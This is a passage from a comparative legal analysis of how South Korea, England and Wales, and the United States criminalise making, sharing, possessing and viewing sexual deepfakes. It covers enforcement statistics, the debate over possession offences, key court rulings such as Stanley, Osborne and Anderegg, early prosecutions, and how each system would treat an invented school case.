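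The Korea Times (2024) reported that the rate had dropped to 2.86 a day by 18 to 25 October. The new offence is unlikely to explain a drop of that size because it had taken effect only on 16 October. The drop did not last, and reports of fakes under Article 14-2 averaged more than four a day over the following year.

The rise in arrests in 2024–25 had several causes. Reports of online sex crimes increased by 35 percent from the previous year, but the number of cases police solved increased by 50 percent, and the share they solved rose from 69.5 to 77.3 percent, so the police were also working harder or more effectively. The law had changed too, and police officials told reporters that the wider offences and better AI tools explained part of the increase. An act that became a crime in October 2024 will add to the 2025 statistics even if it is no more common than before.

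The fall in 2026 is better evidence of deterrence. More undercover work should, all else being equal, uncover more crimes, yet the deepfake count fell while the number of operations more than tripled. A general loss of interest in reporting doesn't explain the drop, because the total for all online sex crimes hardly moved. Reports of illegally filmed footage rose from 857 to 1,115, and those of other illegal sexual content from 490 to 814. In June the police attributed the fall to tougher law and intensive enforcement, which they said had persuaded people that deepfake crimes are always punished.

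I would put more weight on the fall itself than on this explanation.

The figures cannot isolate the effect of punishing viewers, because the 2024 amendment did much more than that, and in the same period schools taught prevention and police expanded undercover work. Some of the fall may also be a return to normal after the alarm over deepfakes in 2024. If more people now generate a likeness without editing an original picture, some of those images may fall outside the article through the gap that Baek and Park identify. Deepfake crime also remains far above its old level, with the 1,168 cases in the latest crackdown averaging about seven times the daily rate of reports in 2023.

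### The criticism of August 2026

At an Amnesty International Korea forum in Seoul in August 2026, speakers argued that enforcement was falling behind. Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said the law always lags behind new technology and victims' lives fall apart while the justice system is still looking for offenders. Seoul Shinmun's *“디지털 성착취, 사전대응 필요”…AI시대 ‘패러다임 변화’ 목소리* (2026) reports that experts there called for blocking images before they spread and holding foreign platforms responsible.

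The Korea Times described a surge in deepfake crime, but its figures from the forum were for the 2025 crackdown, and police had already announced in June that the number was falling. The critics' point about removal does not depend on the trend. Kim Byung-joon of the state body that orders the removal of illegal content said overseas sites rarely comply and his organisation cannot force them to. It can ask Korean internet providers to block a site, but the original file stays online.

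The police officer on the panel, Cho Seung-no of the Seoul force, agreed with much of this. He said that many young suspects saw the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they were committing a serious crime. He urged South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime that 81 countries had ratified by November 2025. In 2023, the Council of Europe invited South Korea to join. Police also want liaison offices in the countries where the large platforms are based.

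Police gave a fuller reply with the November results, saying they had caught 38 people who ran illegal sites, detained 16 of them, and shut down about 70 sites or destroyed their original videos. They promised to pursue everyone from the people who run the distribution networks to those who consume the material.

Women's groups have complaints that more arrests would not settle. Activists told New Lines Magazine in 2024 that courts were too lenient with offenders, that police were dismissive towards victims, and that the government treated deepfakes as an isolated problem instead of a form of violence against women. The Seoul police answered that they were responding strictly and had set up a special task force, but did not address questions about why the public distrusts them. Edaily reports that many offenders believe a fake picture harms nobody, and that experts at a November 2026 meeting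 in Seoul said preventing reoffending means correcting that belief.

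## What does British law punish, and why not possession of fake images of adults?

England and Wales punish people who share, threaten to share, create or request synthetic intimate images of adults, but not people who only keep or watch them. The South Korean defendant who had 195 old fakes on his phone would not have broken English law just by keeping them. A parliamentary committee and several campaign groups have asked for a possession offence. The government refused, mainly because it thought prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone who kept an image had no good reason to believe the woman had consented.

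### Sharing and threatening to share

The *Online Safety Act 2023* added the sharing offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66B, which took effect on 31 January 2024. Someone commits the basic offence by intentionally sharing a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The words "appears to show" mean that the offence covers fakes. The maximum sentence is six months in prison.

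Someone who shares the image to cause her alarm, distress or humiliation faces up to two years in prison, even if he mistakenly believed she consented. The maximum is the same if he shares it for his own or another person's sexual gratification, but he can't be convicted if he reasonably believed she consented. Threatening to share it also carries up to two years if he intends her, or someone who knows her, to fear that he will carry out the threat, or is reckless about whether they will. Prosecutors in a threat case don't have to prove that the image exists.

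An "intimate state" includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear or transparent clothing. A blurred image still counts if the blurring covers no more than underwear would. The definition excludes most things people ordinarily see in public, so a fake that puts a woman in a swimsuit on a beach may fall outside it.

A person shares an image by giving it, showing it or making it available to someone else, so showing a friend the image on a phone is enough. The company whose service carries the image does not count as sharing it. A defendant charged with the basic offence has a defence if he proves he had a reasonable excuse, which might cover a friend who forwards a fake to the woman it depicts to warn her.

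Prosecutors also had to bring a case for the basic offence within six months of the sharing, and many victims do not discover an image that soon. *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee, noted that if a woman found a fake of herself after nine months, prosecutors could charge the man with creating it but not with the arguably worse offence of sharing it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the limit to three years, provided that prosecutors act within six months of having enough evidence, but this change had not taken effect by July.

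### Creating and requesting

In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, advised against punishing people who only make a fake. It thought that an offence of making would be hard to enforce and that a sharing offence would deal with the worst consequences (quoted in Reece-Greenhalgh, *Deepfakes and the criminal law*). It also thought a possession offence would be hard to enforce.

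Campaigners disagreed, and in 2025 the government accepted their case for punishing people who make fakes, but not people who possess them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create a fake (section 66E) or request one (section 66F) from 6 February 2026. Section 66E avoids the gap that Baek and Park found in South Korean law because it does not require an original recording. It covers a picture that a model generates from nothing if the picture looks like a photograph of the woman.

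Section 66F covers requesting a fake, agreeing to someone's offer to make one, and meeting the conditions of such an offer, for example by paying. Asking for a particular detail in a fake that someone else has ordered is also an offence.

In England, creating or requesting a fake carries a maximum sentence of six months. In South Korea, the maximum is seven years for making one and three years for watching one. Prosecutors have the longer time limit of three years for both English offences. Defendants again have a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse, and ministers must publish a review of how that defence works before February 2028.

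Reece-Greenhalgh, a criminal defence solicitor writing while the offences were still before Parliament, predicted three difficulties with section 66E. The word "creates" is undefined. Police who find fakes on a phone would have to prove that the owner made them, and the owner could say that someone else sent them. She also worried that the offence would catch teenage boys who experiment with the software and never mean to show anyone the result.

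The sharing, creating and requesting offences apply only in England and Wales. In Scotland, a 2016 Act made it an offence to disclose intimate images, including altered ones, if the person intends to cause fear, alarm or distress or is reckless about causing it. The offence does not cover creating the images. In October 2026 a committee of the Scottish Parliament opened an inquiry into whether existing laws on AI-made intimate images are adequate, according to Scottish Legal News' *Criminal Justice Committee launches inquiry into deepfakes*. Northern Ireland also makes its own criminal law, and Bailie compared foreign offences as part of the Assembly's work on a bill.

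### The dispute over possession

In 2025 the Women and Equalities Committee recommended a possession offence covering both genuine and fake intimate images. Its inquiry had found that about 10 percent of intimate images shared without consent stay online, often on overseas sites devoted to such abuse. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025) supported the recommendation and asked that the law treat these images like child abuse images and that internet companies block foreign sites that carry them.

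The government rejected the proposal in May 2025 for two reasons, quoted in SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse*. Ministers said it would be difficult to establish that someone possessed an image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. They also thought it unclear what the offence would add to the powers that already apply once someone has shared an image unlawfully.

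SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, replied that courts already decide what defendants knew and intended in cases about child abuse images. It argued that a person who keeps an image can use it for blackmail or upload it again, and that victims live in fear of this even after the offender has served his sentence. It compared the law to letting a thief keep stolen goods if he promises not to use them.

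The comparison with child abuse images is the weakest part of the campaigners' case. Consent is irrelevant when an image shows a child, so a police officer can usually tell from the file that it is illegal. The committee's chair, Sarah Owen, conceded in her June 2025 letter that nobody can do this with an adult's image. She drew a different conclusion from the government's, and asked for a civil process that would let victims have an image confirmed as non-consensual and entered in a registry. The tools the Internet Watch Foundation uses against child abuse imagery would then be available for images of adults too. On this reasoning, blocking depends mainly on a reliable way to confirm that an image is illegal, which a possession offence alone would not provide.

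Parliament has taken some steps against non-consensual images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires ministers to designate a registry, possibly the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet services information about these images. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report.

The government's difficulty over consent varies with who possesses the image. A stranger who saves a nude from a pornography site may not know that it is fake or that the woman objects, whereas a man who saves a fake of his colleague from a group chat knows much more. To convict someone of sharing or creating a fake, prosecutors must already prove that the person depicted did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe there was consent. South Korea has no special rule on this point because prosecutors there must prove intent anyway.

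The government's other reason is less convincing, because powers over unlawful sharing apply to the person who shared the image and the site that hosts it, but not to other members of a chat group who saved copies.

A possession offence would also make section 66E easier to enforce, since police would no longer have to work out who had made the fakes on a suspect's phone. But for the same reason, people could face prosecution over files they never asked for, and Reece-Greenhalgh's worry about teenage boys would apply to many more of them. British possession offences for other kinds of image give a defence to people who were sent a file unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

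The 2026 Act creates one offence close to possession. A person who receives an intimate image for temporary viewing, for example in an app that deletes pictures after a few seconds, will commit an offence by making a lasting copy without the sender's consent. The offence applies only when the person in the picture sent it herself, so it does not help a woman who is the subject of someone else's fake.

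Ministers have not reopened the question of possession. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), published on 2 December, is open for eight weeks and covers real, altered and synthetic images used to degrade or harm women, including non-intimate ones. Its examples are of people posting material, such as an ordinary photograph with sexualised comments or footage from smart glasses. Campaigners could still raise possession, since the ministry is asking about harms that current law may not fully cover. But the End Violence Against Women Coalition responded to the launch by asking for a focus beyond criminal law, on civil remedies and regulation.

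### Images that are illegal to possess

Britain has possession offences for several kinds of sexual image, regardless of who made the image. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* covers two of these offences. Three more came into force on 6 November 2026 under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

| Kind of image | Does it include synthetic images? | Maximum for possession |
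|---|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Yes, if they look like photographs | 5 years |
| Prohibited images of children | Yes, including drawings and cartoons | 3 years |
| Extreme pornography, such as realistic scenes of rape or life-threatening violence | Yes, if the people look real | 2 or 3 years |
| Strangulation or suffocation | Yes, if the people look real | 2 years |
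| Penetrative sex between certain relatives, real or pretended | Yes, if the people look real | 2 years |
| Sex involving a person who is, or pretends to be, under 16 | Yes, if the people look real | 3 years |
| Other synthetic intimate images of real adults | – | No offence |

The pornography offences depend on what a reasonable person would think on seeing the image, and the people in it need not exist. So it is a crime to possess a realistic AI picture of an invented woman being strangled during sex, but not a fake nude of a real neighbour. Some fakes of real adults are also illegal to possess, because they show rape, strangulation or another listed act.

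The difference lies in what Parliament was trying to prevent. The Ministry of Justice justifies the new offences by the risk that such pornography normalises harmful or illegal behaviour. That risk does not depend on whether a woman agreed to appear, so a court can decide the matter from the picture, without the evidence about consent that worried ministers in 2025.

People have a defence to the new offences if they had not seen the image and had no reason to suspect what it was, if they received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had a legitimate reason for having it. A participant in the act shown may also have a defence. The ministry told the public to delete such images before 6 November because possession is a continuing act. In April, the South Korean Supreme Court took the same view of old files.

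English law also comes close to criminalizing the viewing of indecent images of children. Reece-Greenhalgh explains that courts have interpreted "making" such an image broadly, so that it can include downloading or storing one. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that deliberately calling up an indecent image of a child on a screen counts as making it. Making carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for possession. If courts gave "creating" in section 66E the same meaning, a person who saved a fake of an adult would be guilty of creating it. Reece-Greenhalgh assumes that they will not, and Parliament's choice of a different word supports that assumption.

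### How often police charge somebody

Police in England and Wales charge a suspect in about one in twenty recorded cases of intimate image abuse. Jones, in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, reports outcomes from 25 of the 43 police forces, not including London's Metropolitan Police. Jones obtained them through freedom of information requests on behalf of the domestic abuse charity Refuge. Between July 2021 and February 2026 those forces recorded 21,905 offences and charged or summonsed someone for 1,047 of them, or 4.8 percent. The figures combine genuine and altered images, so they do not give a separate rate for fakes, and some of the latest cases were probably still open.

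Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, but charges hardly changed, from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8 to 4.5 percent. Over the whole period, the rate varied between forces from 10.4 percent in Cheshire to 0.9 percent in Dyfed-Powys, where police recorded 112 offences and brought one charge.

Police identified a suspect but charged nobody in 12,265 of these cases, 56 percent of the total. In 6,848 of them, the victim withdrew or could not support the investigation. In the other 5,417, the victim supported it but there was not enough evidence. Including the cases that led to a charge, the forces identified a suspect in at least 61 percent. South Korean police reported solving 77 percent of online sex crimes in 2024–25. If "solved" means they found a suspect, British forces are not as far behind as their 4.8 percent charge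 rate suggests.

In October 2026 campaigners and lawyers filed a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a widespread failing in policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* puts the 2025 charge rate at 4.5 percent across 39 forces, which matches Refuge's figure for the year to June 2025. It reports 569 charges in 2025/26, while the Revenge Porn Helpline received almost 25,000 reports in 2025. Among survivors in its survey who had gone to the police, 48 percent said they would not do so again. Survivors chose whether to respond, so the survey may not represent everyone who reports to the police.

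A possession offence would not stop victims from withdrawing. It could help in some of the cases that fail for lack of evidence, but only if police seized and searched the suspect's devices. Refuge's staff say that officers are often slow to do so.

No force or prosecutor appears to have announced a conviction under section 66E by early December 2026. The offence covers only images created from 6 February onwards, and police have little reason to examine the computer of someone who shows nobody the images he makes. Known prosecutions involving fakes began after the images were shared. 2KBW's *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026) describes a man who posted altered pictures of women he knew on a website, with captions about abusing them. Police learned of the site in January 2024, after a woman found more than 100 images of herself there, including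 altered photographs from her wedding day.

*Man jailed for over two years*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports an earlier case in which a man made 266 deepfakes between July 2023 and January 2024 and shared them online. Some of the images used children's faces. Section 66B took effect only on 31 January 2024, so prosecutors probably relied mostly on older offences.

Police have had more success with AI child sexual abuse material, for which they can use older and broader offences. Sussex Police's *Heathfield man sentenced for creating child sex images using AI* (2025) reports one of the first such sentences in Sussex. Officers had linked the man to the online distribution of an indecent image of a child, and found thousands of illicit pictures. Essex Police's *Harlow* (2026) reports a prison sentence in May for a sex offender who used AI to make indecent images of children.

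### Image deletion orders

Without a possession offence, an offender could serve his sentence and still have the pictures. Refuge's staff have supported women in cases where police returned a suspect's device with the images still on it and only told him not to share them again.

Courts could already take images from a person they had convicted. A deprivation order takes away property that an offender used to commit the crime, and under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* this includes the fake itself and anything that contains it, such as a laptop. The CPS has reminded prosecutors to ask for these orders. But taking a laptop does not delete a copy stored in an online account.

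The image deletion order, a new power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is meant to fill that gap. A court that convicts someone of sharing, threatening to share, creating or requesting an intimate image can order him to put the image beyond use, as far as is reasonably practicable. He must destroy physical copies, delete files so that nobody can recover them, and remove or permanently hide anything he has put online. The order can also cover any other intimate images of the victim under his control, even if they played no part in the crime. If the court makes no order for the image at issue, it must give reasons.

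Someone who disobeys the order without a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison, compared with six months for creating the fake. For a convicted offender, keeping the image can therefore be a more serious crime than possession is in South Korea. The order binds only the offender, so other people who saved the same picture can keep it. The order also can't apply to offences committed before the power takes effect, and the government had not brought the power into force by July 2026.

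### The invented case in England

If the student makes and posts his picture in December 2026, he commits the offence of creating as soon as he generates it, because it looks like a photograph of his classmate and she has not agreed. Posting it in the closed group is sharing. Each offence carries up to six months in prison, but the maximum for sharing rises to two years if prosecutors prove that he wanted to humiliate her or meant the picture for somebody's sexual gratification. He would have little chance of proving a reasonable excuse.

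The viewer commits no offence. He would commit one if he had accepted the maker's offer to produce the picture, because accepting would count as requesting it.

Someone who saves the picture is in the same legal position as someone who only views it, as long as it stays on his phone and nobody else sees it. Saving the file is probably not "creating" it, but showing it to a friend on his screen is sharing it. A deletion order against the maker could require him to remove the picture from the chat, but it would not affect the copy on the other person's phone.

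If the classmate is 16 and looks under 18 in the picture, it is an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child. The maker faces up to ten years for making it and the same for distributing it. The keeper faces up to five years for possession or ten for making a copy. The viewer could also be guilty of making it if he deliberately opened the picture knowing what it was likely to show, but not if he came across it while scrolling. If the software has made her look like an adult, section 66E still applies to the maker, but prosecutors would find it harder to convict the other two.

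## Why does American law punish publishing but seldom possession?

US federal law punishes people who publish synthetic intimate images of adults or threaten to publish them, but not people who make, keep or watch them. British ministers rejected a possession offence mainly because a lack of consent would be hard to prove. An American possession offence would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state cannot punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. It later let states ban possession of sexual images of real children. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that this exception does not cover AI images of children who do not exist.

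### Publishing a "digital forgery"

Greeno (2025) reports that a student at Aledo High School in North Texas edited photographs of nine girls to make them appear nude. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, was 14, and she was among the victims who testified to Congress, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. The Senate passed the resulting bill by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and its criminal offences took effect immediately.

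The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires online platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one. This covers images a model generates from scratch as well as altered photographs, so the Act avoids the gap that Baek and Park found in South Korean law. It does not cover crude composites, which South Korea also punishes. The image must also show nudity or sexual conduct, so the English offences cover a realistic fake of a woman in her underwear, but the Act does not.

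To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that the person depicted did not consent to its publication. Letting someone make the fake does not count as consent to publish it. Prosecutors must also prove that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that the content is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended to cause harm or actually caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

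The "public concern" element probably comes from the Supreme Court's free speech cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Court gives stronger protection to speech on political, social or other subjects of legitimate news interest. A defendant who posted a sexual fake of a politician might rely on this, although a picture does not become news merely because the person in it is famous.

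If the person shown is under 18, prosecutors do not have to prove harm or a lack of consent. They must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years. The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child abuse under older federal laws, which carry much longer sentences, so it mostly covers nudity that is not explicit enough for those laws.

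Someone who threatens to publish a fake in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress faces up to 18 months in prison if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a genuine image carries the same maximum penalty as publishing it. Courts must order anyone convicted of publishing to compensate the victim and to forfeit the distributed material and any personal property used in the crime.

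Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service points out that a court using the ordinary meaning, to make something generally known, could find that a direct message to one person is not publication. At least one federal court has interpreted publishing more broadly to include direct messages on Twitter, but that case involved another part of the same communications statute. If a court finds the word ambiguous, it may apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law's scope in the defendant's favour.

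Possession appears in the Act only in an exception for a person who "possesses or publishes" a fake of himself or herself. The exception is unnecessary for possession, since the Act does not punish possession.

### Why the home matters

American courts use "obscene" for a narrow class of material that the First Amendment does not protect. The material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Most pornography is not obscene under this test, so adults can lawfully buy and sell it.

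In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The Court accepted that states have broad power over obscenity but held that they cannot use it to punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. It rejected Georgia's argument that the state could control what people read or watch in private to protect their minds. This reasoning applies to viewing as well as possession.

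Later rulings kept the right narrow. A person may keep obscene material at home, but nobody has a right to sell it to him, and he has no right to import it or carry it across state lines, even for his own use.

The U.S. Supreme Court treats sexual images of children differently. In 1982 it held that states could ban their sale even when they are not obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and each copy is a lasting record of the abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possessing and viewing them too. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's home. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market for the pictures, not to control Osborne's thoughts.

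Congress went further in 1996, banning any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because producing a purely virtual image abuses no child and the ban reached material that was not obscene. It left in place a separate provision on "morphed" images, made by altering innocent pictures of real children. The trade association that brought the case had not challenged that provision, and the Court remarked that such images affect the interests of real children.

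No American court appears to have decided whether a state could ban possession of a fake nude of a real adult. Supporters of a ban could start from *Osborne*, since the state would be protecting a real victim rather than controlling what the viewer thinks. The remark about morphed images also suggests that a person can have an interest in a picture even if nobody abused her to make it. But the Court allowed possession bans for child abuse imagery because production requires abuse and demand encourages more of it, and it has never extended that reasoning to adults. A chat group member who saves a picture somebody else made has also harmed her less than the person who posted it.

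The constitutional case for punishing publication is stronger than the case for punishing possession. In 2019 and 2020, the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, accepting that protecting privacy justified the limit on speech.

### Obscenity law and invented children

After its defeat in 2002, Congress enacted a narrower law in 2003, Section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind" that show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images, drawings and cartoons, and the minor need not exist. The obscenity requirement avoids the main flaw of the 1996 law, and prosecutors can use the section against people who produce, distribute or receive such images. But the section also punishes possession, and *Stanley* protects possession of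 obscene material at home.

Two rulings by the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, leave open whether the government can punish a person solely for what he keeps at home. In 2019, the court upheld the possession clause against a claim that it was invalid on its face, meaning regardless of the facts of any case. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, it upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review his case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) describes the case as one about a hand-drawn cartoon with no real or real-looking person in it.

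### United States v. Anderegg

That question arose from a report by Meta in October 2023. An Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children and said he had made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many depicting children in sexual acts, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*. The government concedes that the images behind the charges depict no real child.

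Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and separately with transferring obscene material to a child under 16. He asked the court to dismiss the possession charge, relying on *Stanley*. District Judge James Peterson agreed in 2025 that the First Amendment protected private possession of the images, and dismissed only that charge. The government appealed.

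A three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Its opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), first addresses the government's attempts to distinguish *Stanley*. Prosecutors argued that the case fell under Congress's power over interstate commerce because Anderegg's laptop and software had crossed state lines. The court replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed them too. Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene images of adults. The court disagreed because the 1969 decision had depended on where the material was, not what it showed.

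The government then argued that the danger to real children justified an exception, as it had in *Osborne*. It said that offenders could use AI images to groom children, that the images could make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse imagery. It added that investigators increasingly cannot tell real images from generated ones, so offenders who possess real ones could escape conviction. The Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had considered and rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and that improvements in technology did not allow a lower court to overrule it.

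The 2002 decision said that to justify a ban by arguing that virtual images encourage abuse, the government would need to show a much stronger and more direct connection between the images and harm to children. Prosecutors offered the Seventh Circuit essentially the argument they had made before. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission report found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child abuse imagery had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or alongside the offence. An earlier commission report concluded that viewing the material does not cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences.

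Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. They noted that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make real and virtual images impossible to tell apart. They also suggested, though the government had not argued it, that AI might create demand for real abuse images, because developers had trained image models on a dataset that contained them. The market reasoning in *Osborne* might then apply after all. The court did not have the evidence to decide this.

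The government had 90 days from the ruling to ask the Supreme Court for review, unless it sought a rehearing or an extension. It does not appear to have asked by early December 2026. The production, distribution and transfer charges still stand, so Anderegg could go to prison for making the images even though the government cannot punish him for keeping them. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It also covers only images of invented children, and does not protect anyone who sends them to someone else.

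### State laws

Almost every state had passed at least one deepfake law before Congress acted, according to Beck. Most of the offences involving images of adults punish sharing. New York, for example, extended its intimate-image law to digitally created or altered pictures.

A smaller group of states also punishes people who make fakes. In 2023 Texas made it an offence to produce a sexual deepfake video of a person without their consent, and in 2025 it added still images. Florida's possession offence requires an intention to promote the image maliciously, so it does not cover a person who saves a fake to look at in private. This limit probably makes the offence easier to defend constitutionally than a general ban on possession.

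State bans on possessing AI child sexual abuse material are much more common. Louisiana, one of the stricter states, punishes creating or possessing a sexual deepfake of a minor with five to twenty years in prison. The Seventh Circuit's ruling does not bind state courts, but defendants can make the same argument there. A ban that covers invented children without requiring obscenity also directly conflicts with the 2002 decision.

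Courts disagree about whether people can be punished for possessing morphed sexual images of real children. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), New Hampshire's Supreme Court overturned the convictions of a man who possessed pictures combining teenage girls' faces with the naked bodies of adult women. It reasoned that possessing such a picture does no demonstrable harm to the child if no part of it records abuse. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the possession conviction of a man who had put his grandchildren's faces on adults' bodies, because the children were identifiable and the images could harm them.

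### Prosecutions under the new Act

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, sending them threats and real and fake nude images. He made videos that showed one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual imagery and posted it online.

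Beck describes how the case began. One of the women first confided in Strahler as a friend, unaware that he was sending the messages. After she went to the police, he admitted it and a court ordered him to stay away from her, but within three months her co-workers began to receive the images. She had noticed that the fakes looked glossy and the body was wrong. The Act covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from genuine images, so a defendant in a similar case could dispute whether his pictures qualify. Strahler's plea meant no court had to decide whether his did.

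He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Beck infers from the number and content that he was looking for models made for sexual material. A refusal by any one provider would probably not have stopped him.

404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison in September. Little of that term can come from the Take It Down Act, which allows at most two years for publishing fakes of an adult. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the latter alone carries five to twenty years.

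The next known cases better show what the Act adds. On 20 May 2026 the FBI arrested two men, from New Jersey and Texas, whom prosecutors accuse of posting thousands of images and videos to pornography sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, one posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, which drew millions of views. The other posted about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures. Both men face up to two years in prison if convicted. Neither is accused of stalking anyone, so without the Act federal prosecutors might have had no suitable charge.

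Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June they seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site, American investigators shared evidence with France through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice. The department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) reports the seizure of two more sites in October, in an operation against child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. At the state level, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 sites in September that used the likenesses of 1,200 people, according to Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*.

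A judge can approve a seizure on probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, so no contested case has yet tested the Act's definitions or its limits on speech.

Beck counted three defendants under the Act by July 2026 and doubted that it would do much about isolated fakes of a classmate or former partner. The early cases support that doubt, since they involve either persistent harassment or very large collections. South Korean police caught 1,438 people in deepfake cases in one year, but the comparison is rough because the American figure covers only one federal law and leaves out state prosecutions.

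Federal prosecutors have more options when the victim is a child. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* describes an Ohio man who distributed real abuse images and used AI to turn photographs and videos of children he knew into sexual ones. In June 2026 a Missouri jury convicted a man who had, among other crimes, used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused children, according to the department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026). Prosecutors can also charge possession when the children are real. Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors have accused a 23-year-old of altering photographs of minors with an app and possessing the results.

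### The invented case in the United States

The student commits no federal crime by generating the fake nude of his adult classmate, although he would commit a state crime in Texas. Posting it in a closed chat group is a federal crime only if that counts as publication. Prosecutors would have a better argument than if he had sent it to one person, but a defence lawyer would say that posting an image in a private chat does not make it generally known.

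Prosecutors would also have to prove harm or an intention to cause it. The classmate does not know about the picture, so it has not yet distressed her. The group knows that it is fake, which weakens a claim that it damaged her reputation. The case would be easier to prove if she found out, or if the maker's messages showed that he wanted to humiliate her. The picture should still count as a digital forgery even though the group knows it is fake, because the definition concerns how it looks.

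Neither viewing nor keeping the picture is a federal offence. Florida could convict someone for keeping it only if they meant to promote it maliciously. In South Korea, viewing or keeping it is punishable by up to three years in prison.

If the classmate is 16, much depends on what the picture shows. A simple nude may not show the "sexually explicit conduct" that federal child pornography law requires. In that case, the maker would face up to three years in prison under the TAKE IT DOWN Act if the post counts as publication and he meant to humiliate her or arouse anyone, and the other two would still commit no federal crime.

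If the picture is explicit enough, the older law applies to all three. It covers images created or altered to show an identifiable minor, so the maker cannot defend himself by arguing that a model generated the whole picture. The keeper faces up to ten years for possession, but has a defence if he had fewer than three such images and promptly deleted them or reported them to the police. The viewer faces the same maximum if he deliberately opened the picture to see it, because federal law also punishes accessing such images with intent to view them. The ruling in Anderegg's case would not help the keeper or the viewer, since the girl in the picture is real.

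## What do Australian law and its online safety regulator punish?

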